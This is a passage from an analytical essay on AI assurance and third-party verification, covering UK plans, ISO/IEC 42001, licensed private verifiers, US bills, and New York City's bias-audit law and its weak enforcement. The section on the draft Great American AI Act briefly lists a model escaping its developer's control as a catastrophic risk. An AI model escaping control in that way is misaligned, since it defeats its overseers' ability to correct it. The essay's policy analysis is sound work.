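The UK government also wants a trusted private market for AI assurance, but it does not think that accrediting firms is the quickest way to get one. In its September 2025 roadmap, it valued the country's market at about £1 billion a year and admitted that the quality of the services sold was unclear. Certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but no UKAS-accredited body issued any. The government considered three remedies.

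| Model | What it would approve | Main attraction | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | Individual assessors | Firms can show that their staff are qualified | Needs training and qualifications that barely exist |
| Process certification | A method, such as a bias audit | Customers get a more consistent service | Slow, costly, and may imply a consensus that does not exist |
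| Accreditation | Assessment firms | Gives firms a recognised mark of credibility | Few standards to work with, all limited in scope |

The UK government put individual practitioners first because it saw the greatest near-term potential there. Demand was growing, and cybersecurity offered a model because the UK already has a council that sets professional standards for the field. The government proposed to begin with auditors, whose work is relatively mature. But it thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body before there was agreement on the skills the job requires.

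The government objected to early accreditation partly because assurance firms do such different things, from testing models to reviewing governance, that it doubted anyone could write general requirements for all of them. It thought accredited certification of management systems might be the most feasible option for firms in the near term. On process certification, it cited a 2021 survey about security products, in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms dropped out because of the cost.

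In ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), Esther Mallowah, the accountancy institute's head of tech policy, argued that assessors can already apply ISAE 3000, a general assurance standard, to AI. Mallowah left open whether the standard is enough without further guidance.

In 2026, about nine months after the roadmap, the government launched the consortium it had promised to build the new profession. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other founding members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body that studies AI and society. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and to map what information assessors need from their clients. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK, the trade association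 that runs the industry advisory group, describes these as building blocks for a future certification scheme that will probably start with auditors.

The existing accreditation system has also begun to cover AI. PECB (2026), a company that certifies individuals, announced that UKAS had accredited its certificates for people who implement or audit ISO/IEC 42001, effective 18 August. Employers can now find auditors with an accredited personal certificate, which was not possible when the government wrote its roadmap. However, the certificate covers management systems, so it doesn't prove that the holder can test a model.

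### Are standards static?

As supporters say, experts can revise a standard without waiting for a legislature, but ISO/IEC 42001 was not developed especially quickly.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2019 | SC 42 sets up a group to study the case for an AI management system standard |
| By September 2020 | The standard is an approved project |
| December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001 |
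| March 2024 | UKAS's deadline for certifiers to express interest in accreditation |
| July 2025 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006 |
| November 2025 | BSI announces the first UKAS accreditation |

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2020* (2020) gives the early dates, and Japan's economy ministry, METI, gives the publication date as 18 December 2023. UKAS invited certifiers to come forward soon afterwards. The standard was published a little over four years after the first study, and it was almost two more years before a British buyer could get a certificate from a UKAS-accredited certifier.

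Revision has also been slow. The committee's AI vocabulary dates from 2022, and ISO still lists an amendment on generative AI as under development, about four years after ChatGPT came out. In 2025, the working group responsible for ISO/IEC 42001 planned only to assess, within 36 months, whether its existing standards might need revision. The EU's legislators, by contrast, amended the AI Act within two years of its entry into force, though largely to postpone it.

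The committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, can also respond by writing new standards. It reported eight publications and 17 new projects in a year, on subjects including the reporting of AI incidents and the risks of generative AI. With ISO's committee on conformity assessment, it has also begun work on certification schemes for AI systems, which could eventually assess whether a company's products are good as well as whether the company is well run.

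A process standard ages more slowly than a performance standard. A performance standard for triage tools that fixed a set of patient records and a pass mark could be out of date as soon as the patients or the technology changed. A process standard that requires companies to assess how a system affects people applies as well to an AI agent in 2026 as it did to a simple classifier in 2019. Auditors can also check controls beyond those in the standard's annex, so a company can add new ones without waiting for a new edition.

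I think this reply succeeds for ISO/IEC 42001, but at a price.

The standard lasts because it leaves out details that would become outdated, including what the hospital most wants to know. Standards for testing AI performance are arriving later. The committee expected to have a standard within about 36 months for testing machine learning systems that do not keep learning after release, and in five years or more for those that do.

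### Who decides what goes into a standard

The democratic objection is that standards committees make political choices without a political mandate. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) makes this objection, but argues that industry-led committees work well when the question is technical and the public has little at stake, as when Blu-ray and HD DVD competed to be the standard disc. They can also handle some safety questions, such as the design of children's car seats, because engineers know how to measure safety in those cases.

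Technical choices are harder to separate from moral ones in AI. For example, the EU has asked its standards bodies to write standards on whether a dataset is "representative". The Institute asks whether representativeness is a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. Somebody has to decide which groups of patients a triage tool's test records must include, and patients whose group is left out have good reason to want a say.

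In practice, few patients will get one. The Institute found that standards bodies charge membership fees, rarely publish their drafts and are hard for newcomers to navigate. Most people with the right expertise already work in industry. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), while the AI Act is free to read.

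BSI responds that standards get their legitimacy from consensus and consultation. SC 42's record partly supports this. By 2020, it had formal links with Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, and by 2025 developing countries supplied more than a third of its national members. But these links do not carry votes, and consensus among those who attend is a weak substitute for the consent of those who don't. The Institute does not think government oversight would easily solve the problem either, because officials often lack both the technical knowledge and an understanding of the groups affected.

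A process standard avoids part of this objection, because a committee that sets no limit on missed heart attacks does not impose its values on anyone. But the company that sells the tool then chooses the limit, and it has even less of a mandate than the committee and more to gain from a lenient one.

The Institute concludes that standards can be one part of AI governance, and compares them with standards in medicine. Medical standards also involve difficult value judgements, but regulators approve new drugs, and courts can hear expert witnesses and find a doctor negligent regardless of the standard. An AI company's certificate is easier to accept where similar institutions support it. Without them, the maker's own view of acceptable risk may be the only one applied before the tool reaches patients.

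## The case for licensed private verifiers who compete

A government could set the limit on missed heart attacks and leave private firms to work out how to hold makers to it. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require companies to buy their services. Gillian Hadfield, then at the University of Toronto, was also a policy adviser to OpenAI, and Jack Clark is a founder of Anthropic, so both had ties to companies that such a system would regulate.

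Fathom, an American nonprofit, promotes a model that works in much the same way. A government would license private assessors, which Fathom calls independent verification organisations (IVOs), to judge the risks of AI systems. "Verifier" here covers the private firms in both proposals. Hadfield and Clark build on a 2017 book by Hadfield. In *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, published in the Washington Examiner, a Fathom author wrote that they and their colleagues there had developed the IVO model a decade ago, which would place its origin at about the same time.

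### How the market would work

The government starts by setting an outcome. In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, this can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. A health ministry might require a triage tool to rank no more than two in every hundred heart attacks too low, but it would not tell makers how to achieve this.

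Firms then apply for licences as verifiers. Each devises its own method and must convince the government that it achieves the outcome. One might test every release of a triage tool on a library of patient records. Another might connect to hospital systems and use machine learning to flag patients whose scores look wrong. Hadfield and Clark mainly hope for inventions like the second, which they call regulatory technologies. In one of their examples, a verifier receives data from self-driving cars, searches it for behaviour that makes accidents more likely, and may also modify the cars' algorithms.

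The maker of the triage tool has to choose a licensed verifier, pay it and follow its rules, but can switch if another verifier is cheaper or easier to work with. Hadfield and Clark want verifiers to compete on cost and efficiency but not on how well they protect the public, because a verifier has to achieve the government's outcome to keep its licence. The government can authorise verifiers to collect fines. Lawmakers could instead make verification voluntary and reward it, for example with an advantage in lawsuits, as California's SB 813 proposed.

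The government then checks the results. It might compare how many heart attacks each verifier's clients miss, or audit a random sample of cases. If a verifier's clients do badly, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

### Two deficits

Hadfield and Clark think that law has a technical deficit, because legislators and regulators lack the specialist knowledge to turn public demands into precise rules for AI. They think hiring more engineers would not be enough, since public employees have little incentive to invent new ways of regulating. Private verifiers would have that incentive, because a better or cheaper method would win them clients. The market could also attract engineers who have built the AI systems being regulated, as well as investors.

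Hadfield and Clark argue that industry standards suffer from a democratic deficit, and they use bias as an example. A 2021 ISO/IEC document offers statistical measures of bias, but courts and specialised regulators treat discrimination as a legal question on which statistics are only part of the evidence. The Ada Lovelace Institute raised a similar objection about "representative" datasets. Hadfield and Clark think the proposed EU AI Act had the same fault, because it required companies to manage risks without setting how much risk is acceptable. In a regulatory market, public officials would set the acceptable level of risk and engineers would decide how to achieve it.

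This works only if the officials are specific. "No more than two in a hundred" gives a verifier little room to substitute its own values for the public's. But one principle Hadfield and Clark suggest is a "reasonably low" incidence of accidents, and somebody would have to decide what is reasonable. If the government doesn't, the verifier will, much as a standards committee would have, except that the affected companies pay the verifier.

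An accredited certifier applies a standard that others wrote, and can keep its accreditation even if that standard is too lax. A licensed verifier writes its own requirements, and the government checks whether they work. If those requirements allowed too many missed heart attacks, the verifier would be failing at its job even if it applied them perfectly.

Accreditation bodies work across borders by agreeing to treat one another's decisions as equivalent. Hadfield and Clark would instead let each country license the verifiers it trusts. They call worldwide harmonisation of AI rules a "pipe dream", noting that an attempt to harmonise medical device regulation, begun in 1992, had failed to produce a common regime after twenty years. In their example, seven verifiers check face recognition systems for fairness, and one of them relies on panels of people who judge cases like a jury. A country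 that distrusts the panels licenses only the other six. A company then picks a verifier licensed in the countries where it wants to sell.

### When leniency pays

Companies have a reason to look for the most lenient verifier. Experiments on who pays the auditor have tested a similar pressure in other industries. A hypothetical example with two verifiers shows how strong this pressure could be.

Twenty makers of triage tools must each hire one of the two verifiers, and each verifier has ten clients. A verifier charges each client $100,000 a year and spends $60,000 on the work, so it makes a profit of $40,000 per client, or $400,000 a year in total. Both verifiers are careful, and meeting their demands costs each maker another $400,000 a year in tests, staff and retraining.

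One verifier then relaxes its demands, so that compliance costs each of its clients only $100,000 a year, and keeps the same fee. The other verifier's clients can each save $300,000 a year by switching, and all ten do. The lenient verifier earns $800,000 a year until the government notices and revokes its licence.

Leniency pays only if *p*, the chance of losing the licence in a given year, is low enough. Suppose the verifier values a dollar of next year's profit at 90 cents today. If it and its rival both stay careful, it earns $400,000 every year, which is worth $4 million today. If it is lenient, it earns $800,000 a year until it loses its licence, which is worth $800,000 / (1 − 0.9(1 − *p*)) today. The two are equal when *p* is about 11%, so leniency pays if the government would catch a lenient verifier less often than about one year in nine.

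The lenient verifier can earn even more by raising its fee. At $200,000 it is still much cheaper for makers, who save $300,000 on compliance and pay only $100,000 more in fees. The verifier then earns $140,000 from each of 20 clients, or $2.8 million a year, and the break-even chance rises to about 67%.

| Yearly chance of losing the licence | Value of staying careful | Value of leniency at the old fee | Value of leniency at double the fee |
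|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4.0 million | $5.5 million | $19.3 million |
| 20% | $4.0 million | $2.9 million | $10.0 million |
| 70% | $4.0 million | $1.1 million | $3.8 million |

In general, leniency pays when *p* is below (1 − *d*)(*L* − *H*) / (*dH*), where *H* is the yearly profit from being careful, *L* is the yearly profit from being lenient, and *d* is today's value of a dollar earned next year. The compliance cost matters so much because a lenient verifier can charge clients part of what they save. In the example, that cost was four times the fee. A demand to delay a release could cost a company that trains the most advanced AI models vastly more than any verifier charges, so the pressure to be lenient might be worse.

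The careful verifier has no clients until the government catches its rival, so it may relax its checks too. If both verifiers' clients then miss too many heart attacks, officials may conclude that their target was unrealistic, even though nobody was trying to meet it.

The example leaves out some reasons for makers and verifiers to be careful. A maker may worry about lawsuits or bad publicity if its tool fails, and would then pay more for a verifier with a good reputation. The government could also fine lenient verifiers, which would make leniency less profitable even if the chance of being caught stayed the same.

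### What Hadfield and Clark reply

Hadfield and Clark accept that verifiers might help their clients cheat on the government's goals, so they say the government must monitor results and credibly threaten to revoke licences. They argue that any regulation is only as good as the government's capacity and willingness to regulate, and that a market could make the job easier. Officials would watch perhaps five or ten verifiers instead of a thousand companies. Verifiers would also have a reason to expose a cheating competitor, and their fees would cover some of the regulatory costs that government budgets would otherwise have to cover.

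Proponents of licensed private verifiers cite two disasters as warnings of what happens when governments don't watch the private firms they rely on. Credit rating agencies misjudged risks before the 2008 financial crisis, while they were shielded from liability for errors and had no formal government oversight. The American aviation regulator's oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

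In the leniency example, all of these measures raise *p*. The careful verifier has lost $400,000 a year and would gladly report its rival, but the rival and its clients hold the evidence it would need. The argument is fairly convincing for triage tools because heart attacks are common. If one verifier's clients miss 2% of them and the other's miss 4%, a thousand heart attacks in each group would produce about 20 and 40 misses, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce.

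Rare disasters provide no such signal. Suppose that careful verification keeps the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand each year, and lenient verification lets it rise to one in a hundred. Over three years, the careful verifier has a 99.7% chance of a clean record and the lenient one has a 97% chance. The government would almost certainly see no difference in outcomes, so it would have to judge the verifiers' methods instead. That takes technical knowledge that governments are said to lack.

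### The Great American AI Act

The main federal version of the idea concerns these rare disasters. According to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. It authorizes the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, to license verifiers. Companies must hire a verifier if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

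Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The draft defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, caused in certain ways, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

The verifier checks whether the company follows its own framework and the law, and judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit covers only something like the first task. The company must give the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems, subject to reasonable security rules. The verifier reports to CAISI every six months, and within seven days if it finds that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer holds.

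The drafters followed Hadfield and Clark closely on methods. An applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and techniques and explains how it will keep them up to date. CAISI's director may grant the licence only after finding every element of the plan adequate. The director must later revoke it on certain grounds, which include the failure of models the firm verified to achieve acceptable risk mitigation and new technology making the firm's methods obsolete.

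The outcome is much less precise than a limit on missed heart attacks. Risk mitigation is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. The draft does not say how many expected deaths a given economic benefit could justify, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree. Public officials would keep some control by approving each verifier's plan and writing minimum requirements for the assessments. Even so, part of the value judgement that Hadfield and Clark wanted to keep in public hands would pass to private firms.

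The draft also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection may be necessary, since few firms would risk being sued over a billion-dollar disaster. But it means that the main risk for a careless verifier is losing its licence, and the rating agencies were shielded in a similar way. The section on verifiers would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

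### From the draft to the FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned the broader Act's part on frontier developers into a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the licensing system but changes several of its rules.

| | June discussion draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who licenses verifiers | The director of CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
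| Who must hire one | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| What the verifier checks | Compliance with the rules, and whether the safeguards are adequate | Whether the safeguards are adequate (a separate yearly audit covers compliance with the developer's framework) |
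| When the duty starts | Within a year of enactment | Within a year of the first licence for a verifier with capacity to take clients, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later |
| If a verified model turns out to be inadequately protected | The verifier loses its licence | The verifier loses its licence, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make |

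The new start date avoids a problem the EU created for itself, where a company may need an assessment that nobody can yet provide. But it also means the biggest developers would have no duty to hire a verifier while no licensed firm had spare capacity.

The change to the rule on revoking licences improves verifiers' incentives. A verifier that reports a weakness and proposes an adequate fix can keep its licence even if the developer ignores the advice, so it risks less by being honest. But the change might also lead verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make their reports harder to use.

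The higher threshold spares smaller developers the cost, but probably leaves only a handful of companies as clients. Hadfield and Clark warned that competition between verifiers might fail if only two or three companies build a particular type of AI, since each verifier needs several clients and a real risk of losing them. A small market might also make the Under Secretary reluctant to revoke a licence if that would leave developers with one verifier or none. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would have the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, report every year on the verifier market and on verifiers' independence from the AI industry. The summary mentions no immunity for verifiers.

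Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill because it sets one public standard, lets verifiers improve their methods and allows the government to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice. But Fathom wanted officials to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent. The newsletter Policy Gradients, which also supports the bill, saw this limit on officials as a strength because the Commerce Department would set licensing criteria and step in only in emergencies. If Fathom is right, a developer could leave a weakness unfixed for months after a verifier finds it.

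Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported some industry resistance to the June draft's auditing and data-sharing rules. In September, however, OpenAI supported mandatory outside reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. That support is weak evidence about how strict the reviews would be, because the bill would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on AI developers in this area.

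Much of the opposition is to this limit on state law. When the draft came out, the AFL-CIO (the largest American federation of trade unions) and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to its restrictions on the states. The July bill's restriction is narrower but still targets state laws on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, including the one in Illinois.

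Neither version had become law by the autumn. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the July bill went to two House committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no further action by early September. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

### Virginia's study

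Virginia's General Assembly decided to study the idea before adopting it. *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* required the commission, which advises legislators, to evaluate a framework for IVOs and report by 1 November 2026.

The Virginia version is closer to ordinary certification than to a regulatory market. Its verifiers would assess whether AI models and applications adhere to "standards reflecting best practices" for preventing injury and property damage, so someone other than the verifiers might write the requirements. It also covers AI applications generally, not only the most advanced models, and harms from those applications may be frequent enough to measure.

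The commission had to consider what risks AI poses in Virginia, which standards and methods already exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. It also had to determine whether there are "identifiable and measurable metrics" of risk, without which a government cannot tell a careful verifier from a lenient one. If the commission recommended going ahead, it had to assess whether the state could license verifiers and whether its information technology agency, or another state body, could run the scheme.

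## The case against relying on private assessors

Even if Virginia could license verifiers and measure the risks, some critics would still think it a mistake to rely on private firms. They object to governments and buyers treating an audit as protection, though few want to ban outside audits. Their reasons are largely separate, so a scheme could satisfy one group of critics but not another.

The mildest objection is that an accreditation scheme may be badly designed. Miranda Bogen, Matt O'Shaughnessy and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva raise it in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), a paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology. They warn that such a scheme could ignore the main ways AI does damage, neglect the harms that affect people most, or benefit AI companies more than the public. For the triage tool, it might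 check how the maker stores patient records but not how many heart attacks the tool misses. The maker could then cite its certificate in its defense if an injured patient sued.

Bogen and colleagues want outside assessment to work, but they cite a New York City law on hiring software as a scheme too narrow to change much. The law's record matters elsewhere because other legislatures now want audits too. According to the consulting firm ML Strategies, Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits of frontier models.

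### What New York City required

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The city council passed the law in November 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after delays. Employers must publish a summary of the audit results on their websites and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately.

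The audit is mostly arithmetic. For a tool that picks candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants the tool selects, and divides it by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. In the city's example, a tool advances 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 black applicants (44%), so the impact ratio for black applicants is 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations of sex and race.

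American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In one of the city's examples, Asian women score above the median only a third as often as the most successful group. An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though it might break others. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* points out that city guidance confirms employers need not act on audit results.

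Almost anyone could be the auditor, because New York City's definition requires no accreditation, training or experience. It requires a person or group able to exercise "objective and impartial judgment", and excludes anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a significant financial interest in either. Every scheme of this kind faces the question of whether an auditor can be impartial about a client who pays the bill. Because New York tested private auditing without accreditation, its results are limited evidence about accreditation itself.

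### What 155 students found

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices in autumn 2023, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The employers came mostly from a list of firms that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for low-wage jobs. The students also did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants.

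The data cannot show how many of the roughly 95% of employers with missing audits broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could buy the same software, and only the one that says it relies on the scores that heavily would need an audit. Outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing audit might mean that the employer broke the law, has no such tool, or decided that its tool was exempt. When they wrote to the employers, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them.

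Employers also had a reason not to publish their audits. A year of daily violations would cost at most $547,500, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help plaintiffs in a much larger discrimination case. In a companion study, auditors said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 ratios the students found were below 0.8, as one would expect if employers hid bad results.

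*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection of 116 audits, all that the researchers could find up to early November 2024. Two of the six researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which campaigns on discrimination. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios, so this finding is closer to the earlier one than it looks, but some employers clearly publish unfavorable results.

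Many of the numbers were also unreliable, because 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group. In the city's own example, the tool assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If all of them were black and the tool rejected every one, the ratio of 0.84 would fall to 0.51, and if it selected every one, the ratio would rise to 1.27. On that extreme assumption, the true value of 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers assumed instead that applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share fell to 28%, which is still large for a test meant to reassure job seekers.

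### What the comptroller found

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller judged New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. The audit covered the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

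The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the test calls that the comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, who write for DCI Consulting, a firm that sells these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department also seldom asked for help from the city's technical experts in another office, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

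The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already published an audit, so the 17 potential violations were found among the more cooperative employers. Nobody has a good count of employers that should have published an audit and didn't.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violators without waiting for complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the comptroller had found.

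### Auditors, scope or enforcement?

Some auditors did poor work. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used randomly generated applicant scores, and others that used invented data giving every group the same selection rate. Over half of the audits contained an impact ratio above one, which is impossible under the city's definition. Some of the comptroller's 17 findings concerned the auditor's independence. Still, Gerchick and colleagues attribute only a small share of the faults to breaches of the rules.

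*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Auditors had no agreed method to follow, and bad ones could exploit this freedom.

| Fault | Where it mainly lay | Would accrediting auditors have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether their own tools are covered | Scope | No |
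| Audits ignore age, disability and pregnancy | Scope | No |
| No limit on bias and no duty to act on the result | Requirements | No |
| Random or invented scores, wrong calculations | Auditors, with help from loose rules | Probably |
| Doubtful independence | Auditors | Probably |
| Lost complaints and missed violations | Enforcement | Slightly, by adding a second check on published audits |

Most of the blame therefore belongs to the scope and the enforcement. Accreditation could have removed the worst audits, but it would not have affected employers that decided they were exempt. This supports the Center's warning about design more than it supports a case against private assessors in general. Sceptics can answer that the scope was narrow partly because of industry lobbying, and that the same companies will lobby over the next scheme. According to research that Gerchick and colleagues cite,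 industry lobbying shaped the definition of a covered tool.

### Audit-washing

A company is audit-washing when it uses an audit to look responsible while changing little. Such an audit may be worse than none, because it could lead customers and regulators to stop asking questions.

When New York's law took effect, news outlets reported that companies would have to prove their software free of racial and gender bias, which the law did not require. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the published version apparently did not report how many applicants were in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

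None of this shows what employers intended, and the law did change some behaviour. *Null Compliance* describes one employer that said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but still used them elsewhere. The paper suggests that the law's most likely benefit was to make employers reconsider whether they needed the tools at all.

Accreditation could make audit-washing more effective, because an accredited certificate is more persuasive than an unknown consultant's report. A hospital manager who learns that a triage tool's maker has an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may stop asking how many heart attacks the tool misses.

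### Outsiders whom nobody invited

Other critics worry about the people an approved list leaves out. Accredited assessors work under contract and within an agreed scope, while journalists, academics and patient groups often find faults because they look where a company would rather they didn't. Few of these outsiders could afford accreditation, and many could not meet rules written for commercial laboratories. If a law or a large buyer recognises only accredited findings, a maker can answer everyone else by pointing to its certificate.

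A patients' group might suspect that the triage tool underrates heart attacks in women, who may describe their symptoms differently from men. An accredited assessor might never test for that if the scheme doesn't require it. The group would have a motive to check, but the maker could refuse to share any data.

New York shows how useful outside researchers can be. The 32 companies that the city and then the comptroller reviewed came from lists published by Cornell students and the ACLU's researchers, whom no employer had invited and no body had accredited. These researchers also noticed that the official formula left out small groups. An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and the audits in *Null Compliance* omitted a fifth of all ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

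The claim that accreditation would push these people out is still a prediction. Employers in New York controlled access even though there were no accredited auditors there. But an approved list would give companies a respectable reason to refuse access, which they already do.

### Testing by the state

The most ambitious sceptics want the government itself to test models for the most dangerous capabilities. To find out whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon, a tester has to know which answers would help. Governments keep some of that knowledge secret and may not want to share it with a firm that has other clients. A public agency also doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and it can act on a bad result without waiting for an outside report. The Center for Democracy and Technology describes one proposal in which a government body would approve AI systems before release.

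The United States has adopted a much weaker version. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release. Developers take part voluntarily (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The director of the National Security Agency leads the decision on which models qualify. The White House said it wanted companies to share models with advanced hacking abilities so that the government could secure critical infrastructure, and insisted that it was not overseeing all new models.

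The order does not cover most of this field, including the harms addressed by New York's hiring law and a triage tool that misses heart attacks. A developer can also decline the review. The order seems to leave out models that a company uses internally and never releases, since the review is tied to a public release.

State testing has problems of its own. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but warned that the NSA director's discretion could be used against companies in dispute with the government, such as Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court. Private certifiers work to standards that outsiders can buy, but the government had not published the framework behind its reviews. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the president to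 publish it. They feared that sharing it only with the largest AI companies would entrench those companies and let them capture the regulator.

### Who would do the work instead?

Defenders of private assessment reply that public agencies lack the staff. New York's department said it lacked the resources even to check documents that companies had already posted, and testing advanced models is much harder. *Ecosystem Requirements*, from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, reports that many commenters wanted more investment in assessors and more professional training. It also cites research in favour of accrediting assessors.

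But the shortage also affects private assessors, who recruit from the same small pool of experts. NTIA describes a wide gap between the demand for experts in responsible AI and the supply. Public budgets partly determine how many of them work for the government. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants legislators to give enforcement agencies in-house staff and require companies to undergo independent outside testing. New York has begun to do something like the first. The mayor plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450, and a new division has 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). But the staff will also have to cover issues ranging from subscription traps to delivery workers' pay, so they can spend only some of their time on hiring software.

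The other reply is that legislators can write accreditation rules that protect uninvited researchers. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports on a workshop that discussed the need for "safe harbors", which would shield outside evaluators from legal action over good-faith testing. An accreditation scheme could go further by requiring accredited assessors to investigate credible complaints from outsiders, and by suspending the certificate of any maker that threatens to sue a researcher. It could also send every audit to a public archive. New York never set one up, and both studies of its law recommend doing so.

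This answers the fear of exclusion well if legislators include such terms from the start. But protection from lawsuits would have done little for the Cornell students, who mainly lacked information. An access rule would also have to give outsiders data, such as the triage tool's error rates for men and women, and some authority would have to decide which outsiders qualify.

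## Can an assessor be independent of the company that pays it?

Full access to a triage tool's error rates achieves little if the assessor would rather not find a fault. In most schemes, the maker chooses its assessor, pays the fee and can hire another firm next time. An assessor that reports too many missed heart attacks may lose the client, and other makers may hear about it. It can avoid this without lying by testing fewer patient records, accepting the maker's explanation for an odd result, or recording a major failure as a minor one.

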